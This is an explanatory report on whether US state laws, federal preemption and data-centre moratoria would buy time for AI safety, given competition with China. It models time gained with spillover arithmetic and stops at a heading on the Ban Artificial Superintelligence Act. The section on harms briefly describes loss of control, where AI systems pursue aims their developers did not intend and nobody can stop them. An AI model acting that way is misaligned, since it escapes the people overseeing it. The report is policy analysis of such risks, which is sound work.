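# Would a state or national AI slowdown buy time, given competition with China?

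## The argument from China, and how to count the time a slowdown gains

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), with American companies somewhat ahead. Politicians and companies in the United States often argue that a rule that slows American developers only helps Chinese ones, so AI should be left unregulated. Phillips (2026) calls this the main argument against regulation in the newspaper column *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*. The argument came up constantly in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. President Donald Trump responded the next day that the country was ahead and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Two days later, Mike Johnson,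 the Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium, saying "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

The argument is older than that quarrel. Amodei used it in 2023, when he told Congress that pausing American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) collects this statement and many similar ones from senators, Vice President JD Vance, OpenAI and Google.

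Compute is the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train, test and run AI models. During training, computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. More compute generally produces a more capable model. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time, and only a few companies can build them.

A developer can keep a model's weights secret and sell access to it, or publish the weights. Once the weights are open, anyone can run or alter the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. Most of China's top models are open-weight, according to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*. Some developers also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities, which is called distillation.

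Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. If each generation of models shortens the wait for the next, a few months' head start could matter a great deal. Much of the disagreement about China comes from different views on whether this acceleration will happen, and how abruptly.

### The argument step by step

The legal scholar Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, sets out the reasoning in order to reject it. Written as a chain, it runs:

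1. Regulation slows American developers.
2. China does not slow.
3. China therefore reaches dangerous or decisive capabilities first.
4. The regulation therefore gains no safety, and the United States loses its lead.

How much regulation slows AI development depends on the rules. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written before GPT-6 was released, estimates the cost of the disclosure and testing rules then under discussion in American legislatures. It puts testing at perhaps $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25–75 billion needed to train the next large model. People at AI companies consulted for the essay said complexity, staffing and delay would matter more, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. Tougher future rules might add another 1%.

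The same essay treats a tenfold advantage in compute as worth one to two years. If time gained rises with the logarithm of compute, losing 2% of compute means a delay of three to six days. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, the delay is a month or two. A year-long pause is different because its whole purpose is delay.

Abiri goes further, arguing that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. Much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental regulation, so it is stronger evidence that rules don't have to slow an industry than that AI rules would speed up the AI industry.

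The argument from China also applies to voluntary slowdowns. Johnson told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves and that "if they want to slow it down, they should". David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, similarly told the AI executives that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But if American developers lose six months, Chinese developers gain on them equally whether Congress or the companies made the decision. Someone who rejects a moratorium because of China should be just as worried by a voluntary slowdown of the same length, though there may be good reasons unrelated to China to prefer the voluntary one.

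The claim that China does not slow mixes a point about Chinese policy with one about Chinese dependence. The evidence on policy mostly supports the argument. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that senior Chinese advisers rejected the American calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, and that one of them, Gao Wen, said "development is paramount".

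This does not mean China is in an all-out sprint. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Chinese developers had put more than 700 generative models through a mandatory government filing by the end of 2025, and the industry still moved fast. When Washington allowed limited exports of the H200, an American chip better than the domestic chips available to Chinese laboratories, Beijing discouraged those laboratories from buying it, to build demand for Chinese chips.

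Even if China refused to slow down, an American slowdown could still slow its progress. If Chinese developers learn from American models, papers and hardware, slower progress in the United States leaves them less to learn from. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports an argument of this kind, that China's advances are closely tied to the pace of American progress. Proponents of the argument from China seldom estimate this effect, and in most of their statements they implicitly assume it is zero.

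The next step, that China arrives first, does not follow from the first two, because a country with a lead can slow down a little and still arrive first. *Regulate or Compete?*, an older forum post, makes this point by separating the question of whether regulation impedes innovation from the question of whether the American lead is big enough to absorb the loss.

The word "decisive" implies a further assumption, that whoever first has AI as capable as a human being will gain lasting dominance. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, this idea took hold among American officials after the release of ChatGPT, along with the ideas that such AI was close and that it would arrive suddenly. A technological superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. If being first does not bring that advantage, arriving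 second is an ordinary commercial and military setback.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the idea, arguing that AI development has no finish line and that competitors can copy what a leader builds. It notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. That comparison may be less reassuring than it seems, because four years is a very long time in AI, and some people expect recursive self-improvement to make even a short monopoly enough. But anyone who thinks, as Abiri does, that leads disappear within months should expect a Chinese lead to disappear too.

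### Which harms are at stake

Sunstein himself objects to the last step, the claim that regulation gains nothing because the same harms will arise anyway. The United States didn't need to wait for China before passing the Clean Air Act, because the law's benefits were domestic. Likewise, an American court can punish fraud or libel by an AI company whatever China does. Sunstein would accept an AI regulatory commission on this basis, provided that it guards against serious domestic risks without stifling useful innovation or endangering American interests.

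This exempts much AI regulation from the argument, but fewer of the rules that people now dispute most. In a comment on the essay, Matt Reardon objected that the debate is really about rules strong enough to make people feel secure against existential risks, and that such rules directly affect a competition in which the winner may take all. That seems right, because China's actions matter when a Chinese system could harm Americans as easily as an American one could.

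There are four catastrophes of this sort. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and nobody can stop them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over such fears, described it to interviewers as building a superhuman mind "without understanding what it wants". The second is misuse by small groups, such as terrorists or criminals, who use AI to do damage that once took the resources of a state, such as making a biological weapon. The third is domination by a hostile state, in which a rival government uses superior AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage and dictate terms to everyone else. The fourth is war between great powers such as the United States and China, which the contest over AI might itself set off. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in the Cairo Review, the aggressive American approach to China carries that danger.

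The argument from China conflates three questions: whether a slowdown delays the capability's first arrival anywhere in the world, whether the United States still gets it before China, and whether anyone uses the extra time well. A slowdown can succeed on one count and fail on another. People who fear loss of control care most about when the capability first arrives anywhere, while people who fear domination care most about who gets it first.

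### A simple model of the delay

The model below is an illustration made for this report. Its inputs are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured them this precisely.

Suppose that without any slowdown the United States would reach some capability at month 0, and China would reach it g months later. Now the United States delays by d months. A share s of that delay, the spillover share, also slows China, because Chinese developers build on American models, methods or hardware. The United States then arrives at month d, and China at month g + s·d. The world's first arrival is whichever comes sooner, so

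world delay = the smaller of d and g + s·d.

The United States stays first as long as d is less than g + s·d. Moving the terms in d to one side gives

d < g / (1 − s).

The remaining lead is g − (1 − s)·d. Each month of American delay therefore shortens the lead by 1 − s months, and a negative result means China is ahead by that amount.

A gap of six months is a fair starting point, because an opponent of heavy regulation supplied a similar figure. Sacks warned that too many rules could cost the country a lead of six to nine months, as reported by Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, though other estimates run from two or three months to two years. With g = 6 the results are:

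| Spillover share | US stays first if it delays less than | After a 12-month US delay | After a 24-month US delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 6 months | World delayed 6 months; China first by 6 | World delayed 6 months; China first by 18 |
| s = 0.5 | 12 months | World delayed 12 months; a tie | World delayed 18 months; China first by 6 |
| s = 0.8 | 30 months | World delayed 12 months; US first by 3.6 | World delayed 24 months; US first by 1.2 |

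The row for s = 0 uses the assumptions most favorable to opponents of regulation, that China neither chooses to slow nor is slowed by the American slowdown. Even so, a 12-month American delay postpones the world's first arrival by six months, because China still needs that long to get there. The argument from China is therefore right that the United States would lose its lead but wrong that no time would be gained. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which catastrophe a person fears and on what happens during those six months.

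Opponents have a better case against long unilateral pauses than against short ones. Each month of American delay delays the world by a full month up to the limit, and by only s months after that. At zero spillover, the world arrives no later with a twelve-month pause than with a six-month one, and the only effect of the extra six months is to increase China's lead.

The size of the gap matters less than people on both sides tend to assume, because the things that shrink it can also raise the spillover share. Abiri attributes the short American lead to the falling cost of compute, the open release of models and research, leaks, and the movement of researchers between employers and countries. Apart from the cost of compute, these are mostly ways American work reaches China. The United States has a limit of 12 months whether China is three months behind with a spillover share of 0.75 or 12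 months behind and working entirely on its own. A narrow gap is therefore weak evidence that the United States has no room to slow down, unless Chinese developers narrowed it by themselves.

Coxon called for "mutual slowing" by the two countries. If China matched the American delay month for month, by treaty or otherwise, the spillover share would be 1 (s = 1), and the United States would keep its place however long the delay lasted. The Chinese response so far shows little sign of such a bargain. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who think both American camps, those for slowing and those against, are trying to contain China.

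### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is that China might speed up in response. If China saw an American pause as its chance and gained half a month for every month the United States lost, s would be −0.5, and the American limit would fall from six months to four. A 12-month pause would bring China's arrival forward to month 0, exactly when the United States would have arrived without a pause. The world would gain no time and the United States would lose its lead, as opponents of a slowdown predict. Their argument depends on China speeding up by about this much, rather than carrying on as before.

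It is hard to know whether China would react that way. Its refusal of the better American chips suggests that it could go faster if its leaders decided to. An Astral Codex Ten essay reports an opposing argument, which it finds too clever, that a very large American lead might frighten Beijing into making chip production its first priority, so a smaller lead might keep it calm. The essay takes more seriously the possibility that American caution would strengthen those in China who want caution there. None of these effects has been measured, and it is not even clear whether China would speed up or slow down in response.

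A second simplification is treating the spillover share as fixed. Catching up is generally easier than pushing the frontier forward, a point Abiri takes from earlier work on racing. In the first months of an American pause, Chinese developers could therefore keep learning from existing models and barely slow down. The lack of new American work would slow them only once they had caught up and had to find the next advance themselves. A short pause might then reduce the lead by more than the average value of s suggests. Hardware is a further complication, because a law that slows the training of American models does not by itself stop Chinese developers from using American chips.

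The gap may change as AI automates research. If both countries follow the same accelerating path six months apart, the difference in ability between their best AI systems grows, because the leader makes as much progress in six months as it once did in years. With more compute to run automated researchers, the leader might also lengthen its lead in calendar time. Theft or the release of open weights could suddenly close the gap. A month of delay during such a period could be worth far more than a month today, both for safety work and to a rival, but the model gives the two months equal weight.

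Developers can also make up lost time after a pause ends. While training is paused, they keep accumulating chips and researchers keep having ideas, and this overhang may allow a burst of fast progress afterwards. If American developers recovered half the time lost in a 12-month pause, d would be 12 for a capability they would otherwise have reached during the pause but only 6 for one a few years further on. Catching up would therefore reduce both the time the world gains and the lead the United States loses.

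The model does not cover the third question, how the time would be used. Six months might go into testing AI models, learning how to control them, or protecting biological laboratories and missile silos against AI-assisted attack. Little might also get done. Trump said that winning would itself help address the risks. This implies that the months after an American victory would be more useful for reducing the risks than the months before it, which is true only if the winner keeps enough of a lead to stop and do this work, and then chooses to.

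## State AI safety laws and the campaign to override them

As of late 2026, Congress had passed no law on how companies develop frontier models, so the rules that opponents say are helping China are mostly state laws, especially California's and New York's. Those laws slow frontier development very little. California's SB 1047 might have slowed it more, but it never took effect.

### What the laws require

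SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Before training, the developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft of the weights and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

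California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people would use them. A year later he signed SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two laws with a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, and with a federal draft.

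| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Before training | Safety plan, security, shutdown capability | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Before or at release | Risk assessment; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report |
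| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining what they would count as a catastrophic risk, how they would reduce that risk, how they protect their model weights, and how they decide on releasing models and using them internally. They must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days. The transparency report for a new model covers its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of risk assessments. California does not prescribe particular tests or set a standard that a model must pass.

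Very little in SB 53 or the RAISE Act could hold up a training run. A late transparency report could delay a release, but staff can write the report while engineers finish the model. A company could also delay its own release by promising in its published framework not to release a model before certain tests are complete. SB 53 makes it an offense for a company to break its own framework, so such a promise is enforceable, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

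The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had. Hochul's amendments removed that prohibition. Illinois's SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, would add independent audits. The audits would check whether a company follows its framework, but companies could release models without waiting for them.

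The penalties differ even more than the duties. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat, if the model had cost $1 billion in computing to train. SB 53's limit is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all its duties. A company worried about its reputation might care more about the publicity than the fine.

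### Why a state can bind companies based elsewhere

A state can set conditions on what companies sell to its residents, wherever the seller is based. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. The Court rejected the argument that a state law is invalid simply because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. However, a state may not favor its own companies over outsiders, and a court can strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

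A developer that moved an office or a training run to Texas would therefore still be subject to SB 53 if it did business in California. To escape the law, it would have to give up the state's 39 million residents and many technology companies as customers, and probably much of its workforce, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. Leaving would make no sense just to avoid a transparency report, but it might be worthwhile to escape a long ban on releases. A strict state law is thus more prone to leakage, the movement of restricted activity to places without the restriction.

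Two kinds of developer are harder for a state to regulate. The first is a company that has no staff in the state and keeps its best model for its own research instead of selling it. SB 53 covers the risks of internal use, but California would struggle to enforce it against a company with no presence there. This gap will matter more if recursive self-improvement happens, because the most dangerous systems might then be ones that no customer uses. The second is a foreign developer that publishes its weights online and has no American assets to seize. Opponents of state laws are right that they constrain American companies much more than Chinese ones, but how much this matters depends on how burdensome the laws are.

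### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Its supporters have cited competition with China from the start. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said when announcing a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Sacks had complained in January 2025 that President Biden's executive order on AI "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Abiri quotes both men and OpenAI, which told the White House that a patchwork of state rules "risks bogging down innovation".

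That same May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium applied to almost any state law that restricted AI models or automated decision systems. Senators tried a five-year version as a compromise, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump then tried to do by executive order some of what Congress had refused to do. His December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. It also asked for a federal law to replace the state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remained in force. Six months later, states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state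 AI regulations* (2026).

Congress returned to the subject in June 2026 with a narrower plan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had written it. For three years, their draft would block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In exchange, it would put most of SB 53's requirements into federal law and add an independent audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. A press release on Capitol Releases says they narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to overriding state safeguards and to the lack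 of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger Senate draft from September that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The campaign for preemption began as an effort to remove restrictions, but this draft would give Washington the power to block models, which neither California nor New York has. People who oppose state laws on the grounds that delay helps China have even more reason to oppose this draft.

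None of these proposals had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs. Democrats won both chambers in those elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the result but thinks a federal standard has become more likely.

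### How many days the laws cost

There are few estimates of what these laws cost a developer. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested 1–2% of training costs, which is still the most useful estimate. He based the testing part, $25 million or about 0.1%, on the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Their budgets were roughly $5 million and $15 million a year, and he rounded the total up because a large company pays higher salaries.

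If rules raise the cost of training by a fraction c and the budget stays the same, the developer can afford 1/(1 + c) times as much compute. The delay is then T × log₁₀(1 + c), where T is the time that a tenfold increase in compute is worth. Alexander thinks T is one to two years.

| Added cost of training | Delay if T is one year | Delay if T is two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (testing alone) | 4 hours | 8 hours |
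| 1% | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |
| 2% | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 15 days | 30 days |
| 50% | 64 days | 129 days |

The weakest part of this is that it converts every burden into money. A two-week safety check on a finished model delays its release by two weeks, however rich the company is. But even if the 1% is lost time, the delay is short. Alexander equates one to two years with half to one generation of models, so a generation takes about two years, and 1% of that is roughly a week, which means both methods give an answer in days.

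The estimate may well be too high for existing laws. The largest developers were already testing their models and publishing safety policies before any state required it, and a law that requires what a company already does adds no delay. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill. That suggests the company did not expect them to slow it much, though a company can also favor rules that burden its competitors more.

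Six days is about 3% of a six-month lead over China, or 10% of a two-month lead. A difference that small seems unlikely to decide which country reaches a dangerous capability first, unless the two were already almost level.

If SB 53 delays American developers by three days, it postpones dangerous capabilities by at most three days, which is too little time to help safety research. Supporters therefore have to defend the law for the information it produces. An incident report or a whistleblower might reveal that a model is dangerous while there is still time to act, and a government that later wanted to impose a real slowdown would know more about what the companies were doing. State limits on data centres differ because they could restrict compute itself.

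### Fifty laws, liability and small developers

Opponents of state AI laws have better arguments than the cost of one disclosure law, most commonly that fifty states could pass fifty different laws. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act, contrasted its uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork" in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

If each of the 50 states added its own 1% to training costs, and work done for one state couldn't be reused in another, training costs would rise by half. The last row of the table gives a delay of two to four months in that case, which would be a serious loss for a country with a six-month lead. The frontier laws passed so far impose far less than this. They share most of their definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 24 hours meets all of their deadlines. New York and Illinois also require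 large developers to file ownership information, which adds legal work but no engineering work. Costs would rise if states began to require different tests or different changes to the models. A single federal standard would prevent that, so the risk of a patchwork is a reason to replace state rules with a national standard. It is not a reason to have no rules, which would have been the effect of the 2025 moratorium until Congress passed some.

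The cost of liability is harder to estimate. SB 1047 would have made a developer decide whether a risk was "unreasonable", with a large penalty if a court later disagreed. Cautious lawyers might have held a model back for months, a delay that testing costs would not reflect. Abiri, who favors regulation, also warns that "uncertain liability creates paralysis". The duty of care in the Senate draft could have the same effect, depending on how precisely Congress defines it. SB 53 carries much less of this risk because it requires companies to publish documents, and a company can usually tell whether it has done so.

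Fixed costs hurt small companies most. Alexander's $25 million of testing would add 2.5% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train and delay it by four to eight days. It would add 25% to the cost of a $100 million model and delay it by five to ten weeks. Abiri reports a similar pattern in American banking, where 90% of small banks said their compliance costs rose after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and many stopped offering some types of loan. The frontier laws largely avoid this problem by setting thresholds. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model does not train anything with 10^26 operations, and developers with less than $500 million in revenue do not need to publish a framework. The federal draft goes further and exempts companies with revenue below $50 million.

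Alexander is more worried about laws on the use of AI. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make important decisions about people to assess the risk of discrimination every year, notify those people and let them appeal. These duties apply to thousands of organizations, some of which might decide not to use AI. Alexander believes that China accepts being behind in models for now and hopes to win by putting AI to work faster in factories, robots and weapons. If that is China's plan, a law like Colorado's could help China more than SB 53 does.

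From this point of view, the June 2026 draft would have overridden the wrong laws. It would have preempted state laws on developing models, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not laws on using them. It might have removed rules that delay frontier developers by a few days while keeping rules that discourage hospitals from buying their products. Competition with China is not a reason to let states protect patients and job applicants, though legislators may have other good reasons to do so.

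### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri's article makes the broadest case that deregulation would not help the United States even if beating China were all that mattered. It argues that deregulation makes sense only if three assumptions hold: a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, regulation slows development enough to matter, and arriving first adds more to national security than hasty development takes away.

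Abiri cites the speed at which Chinese models caught up as evidence against a lasting American lead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

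The figures show that Chinese developers were learning fast, but they are a poor measure of the lead. When the leading model gets almost every question right, weaker models will eventually match its score, even if they are far behind at harder work. A gap in test scores does not show how many months separate the two countries either, and newer models would give better evidence of that. Abiri also accepts that deregulation could be rational if a year of superiority were enough to secure decisive benefits, but data from 2024 cannot show whether it would be.

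Abiri's claim about drag goes further than the evidence supports. The environmental research includes a review of 58 studies and the example of California's electric-car mandate, which helped Tesla grow. The theory is that a well-designed rule pushes companies to find cleaner methods that also save money. An electric-car mandate creates demand for the product the government wants companies to improve, but SB 53 creates no similar demand for frontier models. It may well encourage better safety testing, but that does not necessarily produce a more capable model sooner. Environmental studies also tend to measure patents or productivity over several years, whereas the argument about China concerns a race in which the gap may be a few months.

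The financial and medical examples have a different problem, which is that they show only that quick regulation is better than slow regulation. Britain's financial regulator lets selected companies try out new products under supervision, and this cut their authorization time by 40% compared with the regulator's ordinary process. In the United States, the median drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 once the Food and Drug Administration had more money and fixed deadlines, but a ten-month wait would still use up a six-month lead. Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence from AI regulation, although the investors were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

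Abiri's most relevant example is ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese search company Baidu, which regulators held back for about six months while they assessed its security. Abiri uses it to show that Chinese developers face real regulation, but it also shows how much time a developer can lose when it needs permission to release a product. Leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, after the paperwork had become standard, so much of the delay came from the system being new. An American approval system might cause similar delays at first.

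None of this shows that state laws are making the US lose the AI race with China. Alexander's estimate is enough to answer that claim, even if regulation doesn't speed up innovation. Abiri would have had a stronger argument by saying that the cost depends on the type of rule, which the article mentions in passing.

The third assumption, that being first makes a country safer, is the hardest to test. Abiri objects that speed brings only a temporary advantage while the dangers last, because rivals soon have the same capabilities and terrorists may get them too. Meanwhile, deregulation would remove safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons and encourage companies to build systems they cannot control. This argument is persuasive for safeguards that cause little delay, but it would be less so if a hostile government could turn a short lead into lasting domination.

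Some safety rules may even help the United States stay ahead. Alexander calls SB 53 the strictest AI cybersecurity law on the books because developers must explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. If this requirement led companies to improve their security and kept a single important model out of Chinese hands, it could add far more to the American lead than compliance takes from it. But the law only requires developers to describe their precautions, so a company with poor security can comply without improving it. A minimum security standard would do more to stop theft, but it would cost more.

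## Data-centre moratoria and the proposed federal ban on superintelligence

Disclosure laws delay frontier developers by a few days because they mostly regulate documents. A moratorium on building data centres would limit compute, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill now before Congress, would make it a crime to build some AI systems. Such measures could delay AI development in the United States by months or years, so the argument about competition with China applies more strongly to them.

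### The moratoria so far

On July 14, 2026, Governor Hochul signed an executive order stopping the construction of large data centres in New York for up to a year while the state writes rules to protect its environment and electricity grid. It was the country's first statewide moratorium, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). It covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). The state is withholding new environmental permits, so existing and smaller sites can carry on. Park's *New York Becomes First State to Ban New Data Centers* (2026) reported that the legislature had also passed a stricter bill, which could last longer than a year and was awaiting Hochul's signature in July.

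Earlier in 2026, Maine's legislature approved what would have been the first statewide data-centre moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. By July, legislators in 14 states had introduced restrictions, though counties and towns had enacted most of the limits in force.

New York's stated concerns are electricity, water, air quality and climate. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants a national moratorium partly because of the dangers of AI itself. In March 2026 he introduced a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW that has the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. The bill would ban new construction and upgrades and halt those already under way. Its definition of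 a data centre includes the equipment, so companies probably couldn't replace old chips with new ones.

The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed laws meeting a long list of conditions, including federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, union jobs at new data centres, and a guarantee that those centres don't raise electricity bills. Its length is therefore very hard to predict. A safety regulator might be ready to start work while Congress was still debating labour rules for data centres, and the extra delay would then have little to do with the danger from AI.

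The bill's findings note that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have said they would support slowing down if other countries did too. The moratorium would take effect whatever other countries did.

### From a blocked permit to a slower model

A large data centre takes one to several years to build and connect to the grid, so refusing a permit today removes only chips that would have come into use after that. It does not affect the models that companies are training now, and sites that already have permits continue to open.

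The developer can use that time to find another site. Several states compete for data centres, and a company that trains a model in Texas can still sell it in New York. A limit on buildings is therefore much easier to avoid than a disclosure law like the RAISE Act, which applies to anyone doing business in New York. Moving costs some money and may take several months, particularly if the new site has to wait for a grid connection.

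Developers can also move existing chips from serving customers to research and training. Suppose a company splits its chips evenly between the two uses, then moves half of its customer-serving chips to research. Its research compute rises by 50%, equivalent to about seven months of growth if compute normally doubles every year. A moratorium could therefore lead to higher prices or stricter usage limits for customers well before it slowed improvements in the best models.

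New York's order is too small to matter much to the race with China. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted projects at $10 billion, which is a percent or two of what the largest American technology companies invest in a year. Suppose, generously, that the order permanently removed 5% of the compute American developers would otherwise have had, and none of it moved elsewhere. If tenfold more compute is worth one to two years of progress, as Scott Alexander estimates, the order would delay frontier AI by 8 to 16 days. With most projects moving to other states, the delay falls to a few days at most. People who want cheaper electricity may have good reasons to support the order, but it adds almost no time for AI safety.

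A national moratorium is harder to escape because the alternative sites are abroad. The Gulf states are the most obvious destination, since they have money and energy and are already building very large data centres with American partners. To close this route, the Sanders bill would prohibit exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country would have such laws at first, so the export ban would apply to Britain and the United Arab Emirates as well as China. Its success would depend on how well American officials could control chips made in Taiwan.

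Critics of a moratorium warn both that projects will move to the Gulf and that China will overtake the United States, but the first outcome makes the second less likely. If American companies build in Abu Dhabi what they would have built in Ohio, their models improve roughly on schedule and China gains little. The moratorium then fails to slow AI development, and the United States has lost construction jobs and put valuable model weights within reach of a foreign government. An effective ban on chip exports would keep more projects from moving, so the moratorium would slow American developers more and put the American lead at greater risk. But the ban would also deprive Chinese developers of American chips, which would slow them somewhat too.

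The export ban could also create an overhang of unused chips. If chip makers kept producing AI chips that nobody could legally install or export, the chips would pile up in warehouses and allow fast progress when the pause ended. More likely, the makers would cut production after a few months, which would reduce the overhang but make the slowdown last longer than the moratorium.

### How long American compute could stand still

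The United States has several times as much AI compute as China, so a freeze would not put China ahead immediately. If the United States has R times as much and Chinese compute grows by a factor of G each year while American compute stays the same, the two countries are level after

log R / log G years.

The table uses ratios of five and ten, both within the range of recent estimates. It assumes that American compute stops growing on the first day and that China does not change its pace in response.

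| Yearly growth of Chinese compute | US starts with 5 times as much | US starts with 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.0 years | 5.7 years |
| 2 times | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |

A moratorium on new permits would add a year or more to each figure, because sites already under construction would keep adding chips. The Sanders bill would not add this time, because it would also stop construction at those sites.

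A freeze could end the US lead in capability long before it ended the lead in compute, so these figures make a freeze look safer than it is. If both countries would otherwise have doubled their compute every year, a one-year freeze leaves the United States with half the compute it would have had. By Alexander's conversion, that is a delay of roughly four to seven months. At that rate, a six-month lead would be gone after 10 to 20 months of a freeze, while the United States still had more compute than China.

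That may be too pessimistic. By the same conversion, a fivefold to tenfold advantage in compute should give the United States a lead of 8 to 24 months. If the real lead is only about six months, Chinese developers are doing better than their compute would predict, presumably because following takes less compute than leading. They would lose that advantage as they caught up, so the break-even point could be from under a year to about three years.

 

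Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree to cap the gigawatts of new data centres each may build. The essay argues that recursive self-improvement depends so heavily on new capacity that even a crude cap would delay it considerably. If both countries complied, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would hold steady for as long as the cap lasted, whereas a one-sided freeze lowers it every month. The proposal would let other countries build more, so American and Chinese developers could get around the cap by renting data centres in the Gulf unless the agreement also prohibited that.

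### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

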